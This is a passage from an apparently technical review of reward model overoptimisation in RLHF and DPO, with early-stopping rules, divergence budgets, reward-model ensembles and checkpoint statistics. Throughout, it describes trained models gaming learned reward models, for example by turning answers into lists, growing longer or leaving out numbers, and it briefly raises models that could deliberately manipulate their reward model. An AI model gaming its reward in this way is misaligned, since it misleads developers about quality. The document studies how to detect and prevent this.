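| Divergence at the stop, relative to the peak | Share of the best gold reward, reinforcement learning | Share of the best gold reward, best-of-N |
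|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

The reinforcement learning curve is flat near its peak, so stopping at half or twice the optimal divergence loses little of the gain. For larger errors, stopping late is much worse than stopping early. Stopping at four times the optimal divergence loses 39 per cent of the gain, compared with 15 per cent for stopping at a quarter of it. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore aim for a divergence below their best guess.

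The peak is hard to predict because its location depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\beta$ in the example is 0.35 instead of 0.40, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41, and if it is 0.45, the peak moves to 11.5. But the curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at 20 nats in either case still gets about 95 per cent of the maximum.

The proxy reward does not show where the peak is. It kept rising roughly in line with $d$, although the researchers could not find a formula that fitted it well. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If the run in the example reaches its peak after 1,000 steps, its KL divergence passes 10 nats at about step 700 and 50 nats at about step 1,580.

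### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, at various weights, the gold reward at a given divergence stayed the same. A heavier penalty only made the run settle at a smaller divergence. They compare the effect to early stopping, since a developer could get the same gold reward by omitting the penalty and ending the run at the same divergence.

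If this holds generally, the choice between penalised and unpenalised runs is practical. A penalised run eventually settles, so the exact stopping step matters less, but the developer must guess the right penalty weight beforehand. An unpenalised run passes through a range of divergences, so the developer can save checkpoints and compare many stopping points from a single run.

At the same divergence, the penalty also raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward. A developer who compared penalised and unpenalised runs by proxy reward would therefore prefer the penalised ones for no good reason. Gao and colleagues caution that their result on penalties may be sensitive to the training settings.

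### Direct preference optimisation can peak within one epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pattern also appears with DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods with other loss functions, and trained each method with seven penalty weights. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones.

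The win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula fitted this curve well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so these data don't determine its exact shape. In runs with a low penalty weight, which allows a large divergence, quality usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the training data, then declined as the divergence kept growing.

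A quarter of an epoch here is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size used. The learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 150 of those updates. The timing is approximate because the researchers evaluated only a handful of checkpoints per run, and a win rate near 50 per cent measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A drop between one pair of checkpoints would be weak evidence, but the decline appeared with all three loss functions and at all three model sizes. The main exception was the largest model trained with IPO, which showed little or no overoptimisation. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately.

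Many developers train for a fixed number of epochs. These results make that a poor stopping rule, because the number of epochs has no fixed relation to how far the model has moved from its starting point. Doubling the dataset doubles the number of updates in an epoch, and a lower penalty weight lets the model move further in each run. A developer who saves only the model from the end of the epoch may discard the best one without knowing it. Saving several checkpoints in the first epoch and having a trusted judge compare them on unseen prompts would avoid this. The alternative is to raise the penalty weight, so that the model moves less as it goes through all the data.

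The training statistics would not have revealed the problem. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a checkpoint's win rate and either its training loss or its accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. They found a weak relation for IPO, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

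The loss may not reflect a decline in quality because it depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose that two judges disagree, so that the data include both $y_1$ over $y_2$ and $y_2$ over $y_1$, and that nobody has rated a third answer, $y_3$. If the starting model is equally likely to give $y_1$ and $y_2$, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model is too. A model that gives each of them half the time reaches that minimum, but so does one that gives $y_3$ nearly every time and keeps $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely. In a real dataset, nearly all possible answers are unrated, like $y_3$.

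A falling probability for the preferred answers, which developers often notice and worry about during DPO, is also an unreliable warning sign. In these experiments, the win rate at first improved as that probability fell, and worsened only after it had fallen past a certain point. The researchers also tried a correction that discourages long answers, since DPO tends to make models wordy. It changed the balance between divergence and win rate, but did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

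### Several rounds instead of one

All of these experiments used one fixed set of preferences. A developer could instead start another round, with new comparisons of the latest model's answers. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If the developer divides a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in each, every round contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the sum is

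$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

For a fixed total distance, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. But if every round runs to its own peak, each adds the same amount, $\beta d^*$. Gao and colleagues did not believe that such constant gains could continue indefinitely, and left the assumptions for others to test.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. In each round they trained a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters (160 million in some experiments), then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They evaluated the language model on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, and repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

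More rounds helped. In the first round the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and ended below zero, so the trained model was worse than the one it started from. By the fourth round, the methods that went back to the original model each time kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. However, each round improved on the last by less, and for most methods the gain was small after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration.

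Wolf and colleagues varied which comparisons the reward model learned from, how they combined the old and new reward models, and which language model each round started from.

Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, was clearly worse. Pooling helped partly by providing more data, since the fourth reward model learns from 4,000 comparisons. But quantity is not the whole explanation, because the fourth reward model did much better than the first even when it was trained on only the newest comparisons and so had no more data. This is presumably because its comparisons came from a model that had already been optimised. The evidence for this is thinner, since that configuration had only four seeds. The study also has no run that collects all 4,000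 comparisons at the outset, which a developer would want to compare with four rounds.

The starting point of each round made a large difference. It was safest to restart each round from the original supervised language model and keep only the comparisons. When each round continued from the previous model, overoptimisation in an early round was hard to undo. In one configuration the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the same data helped a model that started afresh. Its answers had become too similar for further training to improve it much. Starting from a point between the old and new models led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

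Within a single run, a developer who trains for too long can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but if the overoptimised model becomes the starting point for the next round, the damage carries over. A developer who plans to continue from the previous model should therefore choose a checkpoint from well before the suspected peak, and keep the original supervised model in case the next round has to restart from it.

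These results don't establish three rounds as a general rule. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. That threshold comes from other models and may not apply here, but it raises the possibility that the first rounds brought large gains because 1,000 comparisons were too few to begin with. Gains might shrink sooner for developers who start with a large dataset, and last longer for those who collect more in each round or add new kinds of prompts in later rounds.

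### Would a better reward model make stopping unnecessary?

If overoptimisation comes from errors in the reward model, a good enough reward model should allow training to continue until it converges. Experiments by Gao and colleagues partly support this. In their reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxies and $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies grew. By the peak formula, a smaller $\beta$ raises the peak gold reward and delays it. Overoptimisation did not begin earlier in a larger language model, as models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence.

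Larger reward models are expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores. The first is the average. The second is the lowest of the five. The third is the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

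$$R(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_5(x,y)\big).$$

Suppose four models score an answer 2 and the fifth scores it 7, while all five score a rival answer 2.5. Averaging the scores favours the first answer, 3 to 2.5. Taking the lowest score favours the rival, 2.5 to 2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the disagreement penalty lowers the first answer's score from 3 to 1, so the third method also favours the rival. The two cautious methods protect against a single model that greatly overrates an answer.

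Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-N, the cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. The final gold reward was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. Most of the benefit came from the first four members of the ensemble.

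Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious ensembles reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. This is an impressive improvement, but it does not remove the need to stop. If a KL penalty works like early stopping, the successful PPO runs still had a stopping mechanism, though a much weaker one. Most of the experiments also ended after 3,000 PPO steps, and true reward that had not fallen by then might still fall with more training.

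The more serious objection is that an ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preferences instead of a gold model. They trained five base models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but their scores diverged on answers from a model trained to maximise the reward from one of them. Those that shared a base model were more likely to make the same errors.

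Ensembles whose members came from different base models did best. For summaries of Reddit posts, selection by such an ensemble beat the starting model in 90 per cent of comparisons, compared with 87 per cent for ensembles that shared a base model and 85 per cent for single reward models. Coste and colleagues used the weaker, shared-base kind. A likely reason their ensembles still did so well is that reversed labels are random mistakes, which cautious averaging is good at removing, whereas human judges and the models that learn from them have consistent biases.

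Eisenstein and colleagues documented several such tendencies. About 8 per cent of the answers in one dataset were lists, and preferred answers were no more likely to be lists than rejected ones. After training, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. The ensemble did not prevent any of these changes because all of its members gave the resulting outputs high scores.

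The two studies agree that ensembles help but disagree about how much of the problem they solve. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues apply more closely to a developer who works with human preferences. Wolf and colleagues also found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. At 160 million, combining them helped substantially, and the results approached those of pooled data. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, has reduced the computation that ensembles need by sharing most of their parameters or merging their weights, but this does not help if all the reward models give higher scores to lists.

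Ensembles may be more useful for deciding when to stop training than for removing the need to stop. When Coste and colleagues trained against the simple average with clean labels, disagreement between the members almost tripled, but it grew much less with the disagreement penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw reward models agree less as training went on. A developer has no gold reward but can measure this disagreement, and could set a limit on it as an exit condition. A rise would be a good reason to stop and look at the answers, though a steady level would not show that training is going well, since the members may be wrong in the same way.

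### From a simulated peak to a real one

The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. In the riddle about holes and water, the small reward model's top choice among 30,000 answers described a pothole. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge". In the simulation, the pothole therefore counts as the better answer, and the extra selection as worthwhile.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. It may also understate overoptimisation, because the gold model and the proxies came from the same family of language models and could share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this effect in their own evaluation. They measured less deterioration when the judge was a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles than when it was a separate language model that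 had never seen those preferences. To the extent that the judge shares the proxy's mistakes, the simulated peak comes too late.

A second limitation, which may shift the peak in the opposite direction, is that most of the proxies in these studies were far smaller than the reward models developers use, and small proxies are easier to exploit. The language models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. It is reassuring that the peak differed little between models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but that comparison covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

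Developers cannot copy a divergence budget from one of these studies into another project. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same change in reward, partly because some of the divergence is unrelated to the reward. Best-of-N with 60,000 answers reaches only 10 nats, while the PPO runs of Wolf and colleagues went past 200. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward. Even PPO figures may not be comparable with each other, because researchers estimate the divergence differently. Coste and colleagues averaged half the square of the log-ratio between the two models, which matches the true KL divergence only while the models are close.

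The 20 nats in the worked example is therefore not a recommendation for any real model. A developer who wants a figure could repeat the simulation with their own training code, using the best available reward model as the gold model, training a smaller one on its labels, and finding where the gold reward peaks. This would remove differences in method and estimator, but not the errors that the two reward models share. Fresh human judgements of a few checkpoints on either side of the simulated peak would then show whether the budget is roughly right.

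## Training curves: detecting a plateau while a run is under way

A simulation can suggest a rough divergence budget, but a developer can also monitor losses, rewards, divergence and test scores during a run. Most of the options fall under four stopping rules, based on the validation loss, a fitted forecast, an outside test score and the KL divergence. Each rule has a different failure mode.

Much of the recent evidence comes from training on maths problems, where a program checks the final answer. A learned reward model may score a bad answer highly, which an answer checker rarely does, so these results only partly apply to preference optimisation.

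### Validation loss with patience

The patience rule comes from ordinary supervised learning. The developer keeps some preference pairs out of training and computes the DPO loss on them at intervals. Together AI's *Early stopping* describes the version that this company, which sells fine-tuning as a service, offers for DPO jobs:

1. Measure the validation loss at regular intervals and record the lowest value so far.
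2. From the second measurement on, count how many in a row fail to beat that value.
3. When the count reaches 2, stop and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

Together AI stops a job after two evaluations in a row without improvement, though the customer can change this number, called the patience. In its worked example, a customer orders five epochs, or 120 steps, with ten evaluations. The loss is lowest at step 48 and fails to improve at steps 60 and 72, so the job ends there. The customer gets the checkpoint from step 48 and a refund for the remaining 48 steps. By default any decrease counts as an improvement, so a loss that falls by only 0.0001 at each evaluation can keep a job running to the end.

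Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* describes a default number of epochs that depends on dataset size, so the system chooses it before there is a training curve. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, including DPO, and no longer accepts new users.

The patience rule's typical error is to keep a checkpoint whose loss is lower but whose answers are no better. In the summarisation experiments with DPO, a checkpoint's training loss was almost unrelated to its win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that this can follow from the design of the DPO loss, which does not ensure that a model with a lower loss has a higher win rate.

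Even the ranking of the validation pairs can get worse while the loss improves. Suppose one checkpoint puts the preferred answer ahead by 0.5 on each of 100 pairs, for an average loss of 0.47. A later checkpoint puts it ahead by 3 on 80 pairs and behind by 1 on the other 20, which lowers the average loss to 0.30. The rule therefore selects the later checkpoint, even though it misranks 20 pairs that the earlier one ranked correctly.

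A developer can check whether a falling loss reflects better rankings by splitting the loss according to whether the starting model and the current model rank each pair correctly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) did. If the loss falls only on pairs that the starting model already ranked correctly, training is widening margins unnecessarily. The patience rule is still useful for detecting when a model has begun to memorise its training pairs.

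### A fitted saturation curve

Instead of waiting for a curve to flatten, a developer can fit a formula to it and forecast what more training would bring. The largest study of such forecasts used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on maths problems, and in one run also on code, with automatically checked answers and no KL penalty. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. The pass rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours followed

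$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers used the formula to compare training methods, but it also gives a stopping rule:

1. Measure the pass rate on held-out prompts at regular intervals, and discard the unstable early part of the run.
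2. Fit $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ to the rest.
3. Calculate the gain that the next block of compute should bring.
4. Stop if that gain would not pay for the compute. Otherwise train for another block and fit again.

For the researchers' standard recipe, the fit gave $A=0.61$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$. The run had therefore made 90 per cent of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97 per cent by 16,000, and would reach 99 per cent at 32,000. The second 8,000 hours added about 7 per cent of the total gain, and the next 16,000 would add about 2 per cent.

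The formula separates a method's ceiling from its speed. When the researchers allowed longer answers, of up to 32,000 tokens, the ceiling rose to 0.645 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ to 11,272. By the formula, this slower run had made only 34 per cent of its gain at 8,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two runs at that point would have dropped the one that ends higher. Three repeats of the standard recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the difference of 0.035 is probably real. A plateau in the faster run shows that its method is near its ceiling, but a different method may have a higher one.

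The same problem affects rules that compare a run with other runs. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model checks each run every 15 minutes and stops it if it seems unlikely to beat the best completed run. This method stopped 62.1 per cent of runs early and saved an estimated 40 to 60 per cent of GPU time. Such a rule could stop a run too soon if the run starts slowly but would eventually perform well.

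A forecast can be too high or too low. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their 100,000-hour run. When they left out the first 1,500 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, it predicted 0.74. The run levelled off near 0.65, and the sigmoid formula predicted 0.645 in both cases. A developer who trusted the power law would have kept training in expectation of gains that never came. Some runs also flatten early and then recover, which is one reason to leave out the first part of a run when fitting a curve.

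Fits of this kind don't predict a breakdown. Training with one GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of the model's answers hit the length limit and were cut off. The researchers therefore recommend watching the share of truncated answers. At their standard batch size, runs usually became unstable once that share reached 10 to 15 per cent.

Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, a paper for an ICLR workshop, proposed a simpler test. They trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems with GRPO, using LoRA, a method that updates only a small set of added parameters. A program checked the answers. Their rule stops the run when

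$$\frac{r_t-r_{t-k}}{r_t-r_1}\le\delta,$$

where $r_t$ is the average reward at step $t$. The ratio is the share of the total gain that came in the last $k$ steps. If the reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.60 and the last $k$ steps contributed 0.01, the ratio is 0.025, and the run ends if $\delta$ is 0.05.

The developer has to choose $k$ and $\delta$. The ratio is unreliable in two situations. Near the start, the denominator is almost zero, so the result is mostly noise. If the reward falls below its starting value, both differences are negative, so the ratio is positive and the run may continue while it gets worse. A minimum number of steps and a separate alarm for falling rewards would solve these problems.

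The study's main practical finding is that training beyond roughly 70 to 80 per cent of one epoch brought negligible gains. That threshold is imprecise, because on the study's curves the reward rose fastest between 10 and 20 per cent of the run and the plateau began at about 20 per cent, by which point the models had made 70 to 80 per cent of their total gain. By that account, a developer who waits for 70 per cent of an epoch stops well after the plateau has begun. The study also tracked the reward during training, not scores on held-out problems.

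Other maths experiments took far longer to level off. In the larger study, the standard recipe had made only 27 per cent of its eventual gain, as estimated by the fitted formula, when the first epoch ended at about 1,500 GPU-hours. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with PPO on 100,000 problems with checked answers, and accuracy peaked only after about 8 to 16 epochs. Levelling off at 70 to 80 per cent of an epoch is therefore not a general rule, even for maths. Ghosh and colleagues leave RLHF with PPO and DPO to future work.

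A more basic problem with a learned reward is that true quality can peak and then fall. A saturation curve cannot show this fall because it can only rise and level off. Fitting the curve to the proxy reward forecasts the ceiling of that reward. A developer could instead fit it to fresh human judgements or an outside test, but the formula still could not represent a decline.

### A test score set against the proxy reward

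To notice a downturn, the developer needs a score that training does not optimise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, proposed a rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared GPUs:

1. Test a checkpoint at regular intervals, by default every 15 per cent of the run.
2. If the score is lower than the previous one, add one to a count. Otherwise reset the count to zero.
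3. When the count reaches 2, stop the run, free the GPUs and keep the best checkpoint.

The rule does not use the proxy reward, but the proxy reward can help a developer diagnose why the test score is falling. If the proxy reward is still rising, overoptimisation is the likely cause. If it is falling too, training has probably become unstable.

The researchers tested EvalStop in a simulation of 200 jobs on 64 GPUs. Of these jobs, 80 per cent were RLHF jobs with a learned reward. In 60 per cent of the RLHF jobs, the test score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through the run and then declined. In the other 40 per cent, it rose until the end. The rules had no information about which of these patterns a job would follow. "Wasted compute" is the share of GPU time that jobs used after their test score had peaked.

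| Rule | Overoptimised runs stopped | Other runs stopped | Stops that were correct | Wasted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 0% | 0% | – | 34.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Stop when the training loss flattens | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% | 32.4% |
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% | 26.9% |

EvalStop had a precision of 98 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent, and it wasted 22 per cent less compute than training without early stopping. The loss rule did badly because the simulated loss flattened at about the same time in good and bad runs.

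The paper describes the 1.5 per cent as a rate among healthy RLHF runs, but the denominator seems to include other kinds of job. A rule that stops every RLHF run should have a rate of 100 per cent among healthy ones, but the table lists it at 64.5 per cent. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3 per cent, which is still low.

The saving is modest because the second decline usually comes late in the run. If a score peaks at 60 per cent of the run and declines at the 75 and 90 per cent tests, the rule stops the run with only a tenth left. With tests every 5 per cent, wasted compute fell to 17.6 per cent. With tests every 30 per cent, the rule saved less than 1 per cent of the planned compute. When the rule required four declines instead of two, it stopped only two of 200 jobs.

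Noise in the test score causes this rule's typical error. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, about the sampling error of a win rate from 100 comparisons, 91 per cent of stops were correct and the rule detected 89 per cent of the overoptimised runs. At 0.12, these figures fell to 81 and 70 per cent. The simulated declines were fairly large, and smaller ones would be harder to detect.

The simulation contained no RLHF run that levelled off early and stayed flat. If quality in such a run is constant and the noise is independent, six test scores will include two falls in a row 52 per cent of the time. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the developer would be wrong to conclude from those falls that the model had been overoptimised.

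All the curves are synthetic. The researchers generated the declining ones from formulas based on the gold-reward experiments, and they say the main missing test is a replay on real training logs. Their simulated DPO jobs never decline, whereas real ones have peaked within a quarter of an epoch. The simulation also assumes that the test score measures true quality. The 98 per cent result therefore applies to detecting a known kind of curve through noise.

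Frequent testing requires a score that takes little compute. Qi and colleagues found that scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model tracked their small models' accuracy on most tasks, with correlations of roughly 0.62 to 0.84, and they suggest such scores as a better guide than validation loss. Their models were trained on checked answers and not against that reward model, so a developer who wants to use this method in preference optimisation should score the model with a second reward model that is kept out of training.

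### A fixed divergence limit

The divergence limit requires no judgement of quality during the run:

1. Before training, set a divergence budget and choose a fixed set of prompts.
2. At intervals, sample answers to those prompts and estimate the KL divergence from the starting model.
3. Stop at the first checkpoint over the budget and keep the last one under it.

A hard limit on KL divergence serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as keeping the model close to the reward model's training data. Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* lists KL divergence among the metrics for every DPO job, so a customer can apply a limit by hand.

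The typical error is to treat divergence as a measure of quality, since a model can exploit the reward model while staying within the limit. Longer answers can also trigger the limit on their own. If each word adds 0.02 nats, a 200-word answer has a divergence of 4 nats and a 400-word answer has 8, so a limit of 6 nats would stop a model that had only become wordier. The limit works best as a backstop, with another rule expected to end most runs first. A developer can set the limit at the largest divergence at which human judges have confirmed the reward model's scores.

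### Why a curve goes flat

A reward curve looks much the same whatever made it go flat, but further tests can tell the causes apart.

| Cause of the flat curve | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Saturated metric | Score answers from a model known to be better. If it does no better on this metric, the metric is the limit. |
| Exhausted prompts | Count the prompts on which all sampled answers get the same reward, then train briefly on harder prompts. The curve should rise again. |
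| Disagreement among annotators | Have two annotators label the same pairs. If the reward model already predicts labels as well as their agreement allows, more labels of the same kind will add little. |
| Lost variety in the answers | Sample many answers per prompt at this checkpoint and an earlier one. The best of 16 will have got worse even if the typical answer has not. |
| Poor learning rate | Branch from one checkpoint with higher and lower learning rates. If either branch improves, the plateau came from the setting. |
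| Target truly reached | Test on fresh prompts with fresh judges. The score meets the target, and none of the tests above finds another cause. |

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that learning stalls on problems that the model already solves. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is correct, each reward equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. With groups of 16, a problem that the model solves 90 per cent of the time gives an all-correct group 19 per cent of the time. At a 99 per cent solve rate, this rises to 85 per cent.

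Khatri and colleagues raised the level at which their runs plateaued by leaving out of each update any group of answers that all received the same score. They raised it again by permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90 per cent of the time, so part of the earlier plateau had come from the choice of problems. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so the training signal doesn't disappear in this way. But when the scores are nearly equal, dividing by their very small standard deviation turns trivial differences between answers into full-sized updates, and the model trains on noise.

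A flat curve can also mean that the signal disappeared before the model had learned much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes a collapsed run, in which groups become unanimous early, from a saturated one, in which groups still vary but the average is near its ceiling. Changing the settings may rescue a collapsed run but mostly adds noise to a saturated one.

Disagreement between annotators limits the validation accuracy a model can reach. If each annotator independently gives the majority's verdict on 80 per cent of pairs, two annotators will agree on 68 per cent, and a model that always predicts the majority's verdict will match a single annotator on only 80 per cent. A run that is set to stop at 90 per cent validation accuracy, measured against single annotators' labels, would therefore never meet its exit condition.

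A loss of variety in the model's answers is easy to miss because the usual score may still be rising. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy with one answer per problem kept improving up to about 8 epochs, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer out of 16 fell sharply after 4. The model became more consistent on problems it could already solve, but could no longer solve some others in 16 attempts. Entropy, a common measure of variety, is not enough on its own. Khatri and colleagues saw nearly identical entropy curves in two runs with different batch sizes, although one did much better on outside tests.

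The learning rate can also make a checkpoint from the middle of a run look worse than it would after a decay. Two models each had 40 billion tokens of pretraining, followed by the same short fine-tuning. The one taken from the middle of a longer run solved 9.4 per cent of the easiest maths problems within 16 attempts, compared with 18.0 per cent for the one whose learning rate had completed its planned decay. If preference optimisation behaves similarly, a developer should train a promising early checkpoint through a short learning-rate decay before comparing it with the final one.

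Several signs together can give earlier warning than the reward curve. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied GRPO runs in which agents also earned a reward for predicting what would happen next, and some of the runs collapsed. Its alarm went off only when entropy was falling, predictions were near-perfect and episodes were close to their maximum length, all at the same time. The researchers set the thresholds on four collapsed runs and fixed them before testing the alarm on later ones, which makes the test fair. The alarm caught all three later collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With only three collapses, though, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 30 per cent.

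### How many comparisons a decision needs

Most stopping decisions come down to whether the new checkpoint is better than the old one. Suppose judges compare their answers directly and prefer the new ones with probability $p$. To tell $p$ from 50 per cent at a 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the developer needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

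independent comparisons. For a true win rate of 55 per cent this is about 780. For 52 per cent it is about 4,900, and for 51 per cent about 19,600. Halving the difference quadruples the cost. With 256 comparisons, the number of posts in the DPO summarisation study, a developer can reliably detect only a win rate of about 59 per cent or more.

Scoring each checkpoint separately against a common rival takes more comparisons. Telling a 52 per cent win rate from a 50 per cent one then takes about 9,800 comparisons for each checkpoint, unless both answer the same prompts. The retailer would need about 6,700 test conversations for each version of its assistant to be reasonably sure of detecting the rise from 77 to 79 per cent of conversations settled.

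The comparisons must also be independent, which ten judgements on answers to the same prompt are not. If judgements on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them give as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 4,900 to about 13,700. Adding prompts therefore gives more information than adding judges for the same prompt.

It is better to stop a run when the data rule out a gain large enough to justify more training than when the improvement is no longer statistically significant, because a non-significant result may only mean that the test missed a real gain. Suppose five successive checkpoints each bring a real improvement, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, they detect all five improvements only about a third of the time, so the significance rule would usually stop the run too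 early. Ruling out a small gain takes a lot of data. If the smallest win rate that justifies more training is 52 per cent and the checkpoints are in fact equal, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs about 3,900 comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the true rate is below 52 per cent.

### Repeated looks and the best of ten

A developer who compares two equal models once, at the 5 per cent significance level, has a 5 per cent chance of finding a "significant" difference. If the developer collects comparisons in ten equal batches and tests all the data so far after each batch, the chance of at least one such false alarm rises to 19 per cent. If each of the ten tests uses only new data, the chance is 40 per cent. The risk grows because random variation can cross the significance threshold at any of the tests, and the developer acts on the first crossing without waiting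 for later data that might correct it.

The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent false-positive rate by the number of looks. With ten looks, each test uses a level of 0.5 per cent, and detecting a 52 per cent win rate at a given look takes about 8,300 comparisons instead of 4,900. If each test includes the data from earlier looks, this correction is stricter than necessary, and a constant level of about 1.1 per cent at each of the ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 per cent. Either way, the developer has to fix the number of looks before the run starts.

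Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint creates a similar problem, because the highest score tends to belong to a checkpoint whose measurement error was in its favour. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the highest score overstates true quality by 1.54 standard errors on average. With 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint and a true win rate of 50 per cent, one standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the highest measured win rate would average about 52.4 per cent.

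More comparisons reduce this exaggeration, but the developer can remove it only by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and measuring it with a fresh set. If the ten checkpoints all answer the same prompts, they share part of the error. This shared error doesn't affect which checkpoint wins, but it stays in the reported score, so the fresh set is still necessary.

Searching over settings as well as checkpoints adds candidates, which exaggerates the best score further. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports validation accuracy for twelve combinations of epochs, penalty weight and learning rate. The results ranged from 78.1 to 80.5 per cent, and the best was 0.9 points above the average. On a validation set of 1,600 pairs, the best of twelve equally good settings would appear about 1.6 points better than it is, so chance alone could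 explain a lead of 0.9. A developer with such near-equal candidates can take the one that needed the fewest epochs and expect to lose little.

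## Tests of trained models: what gets worse while the target score improves

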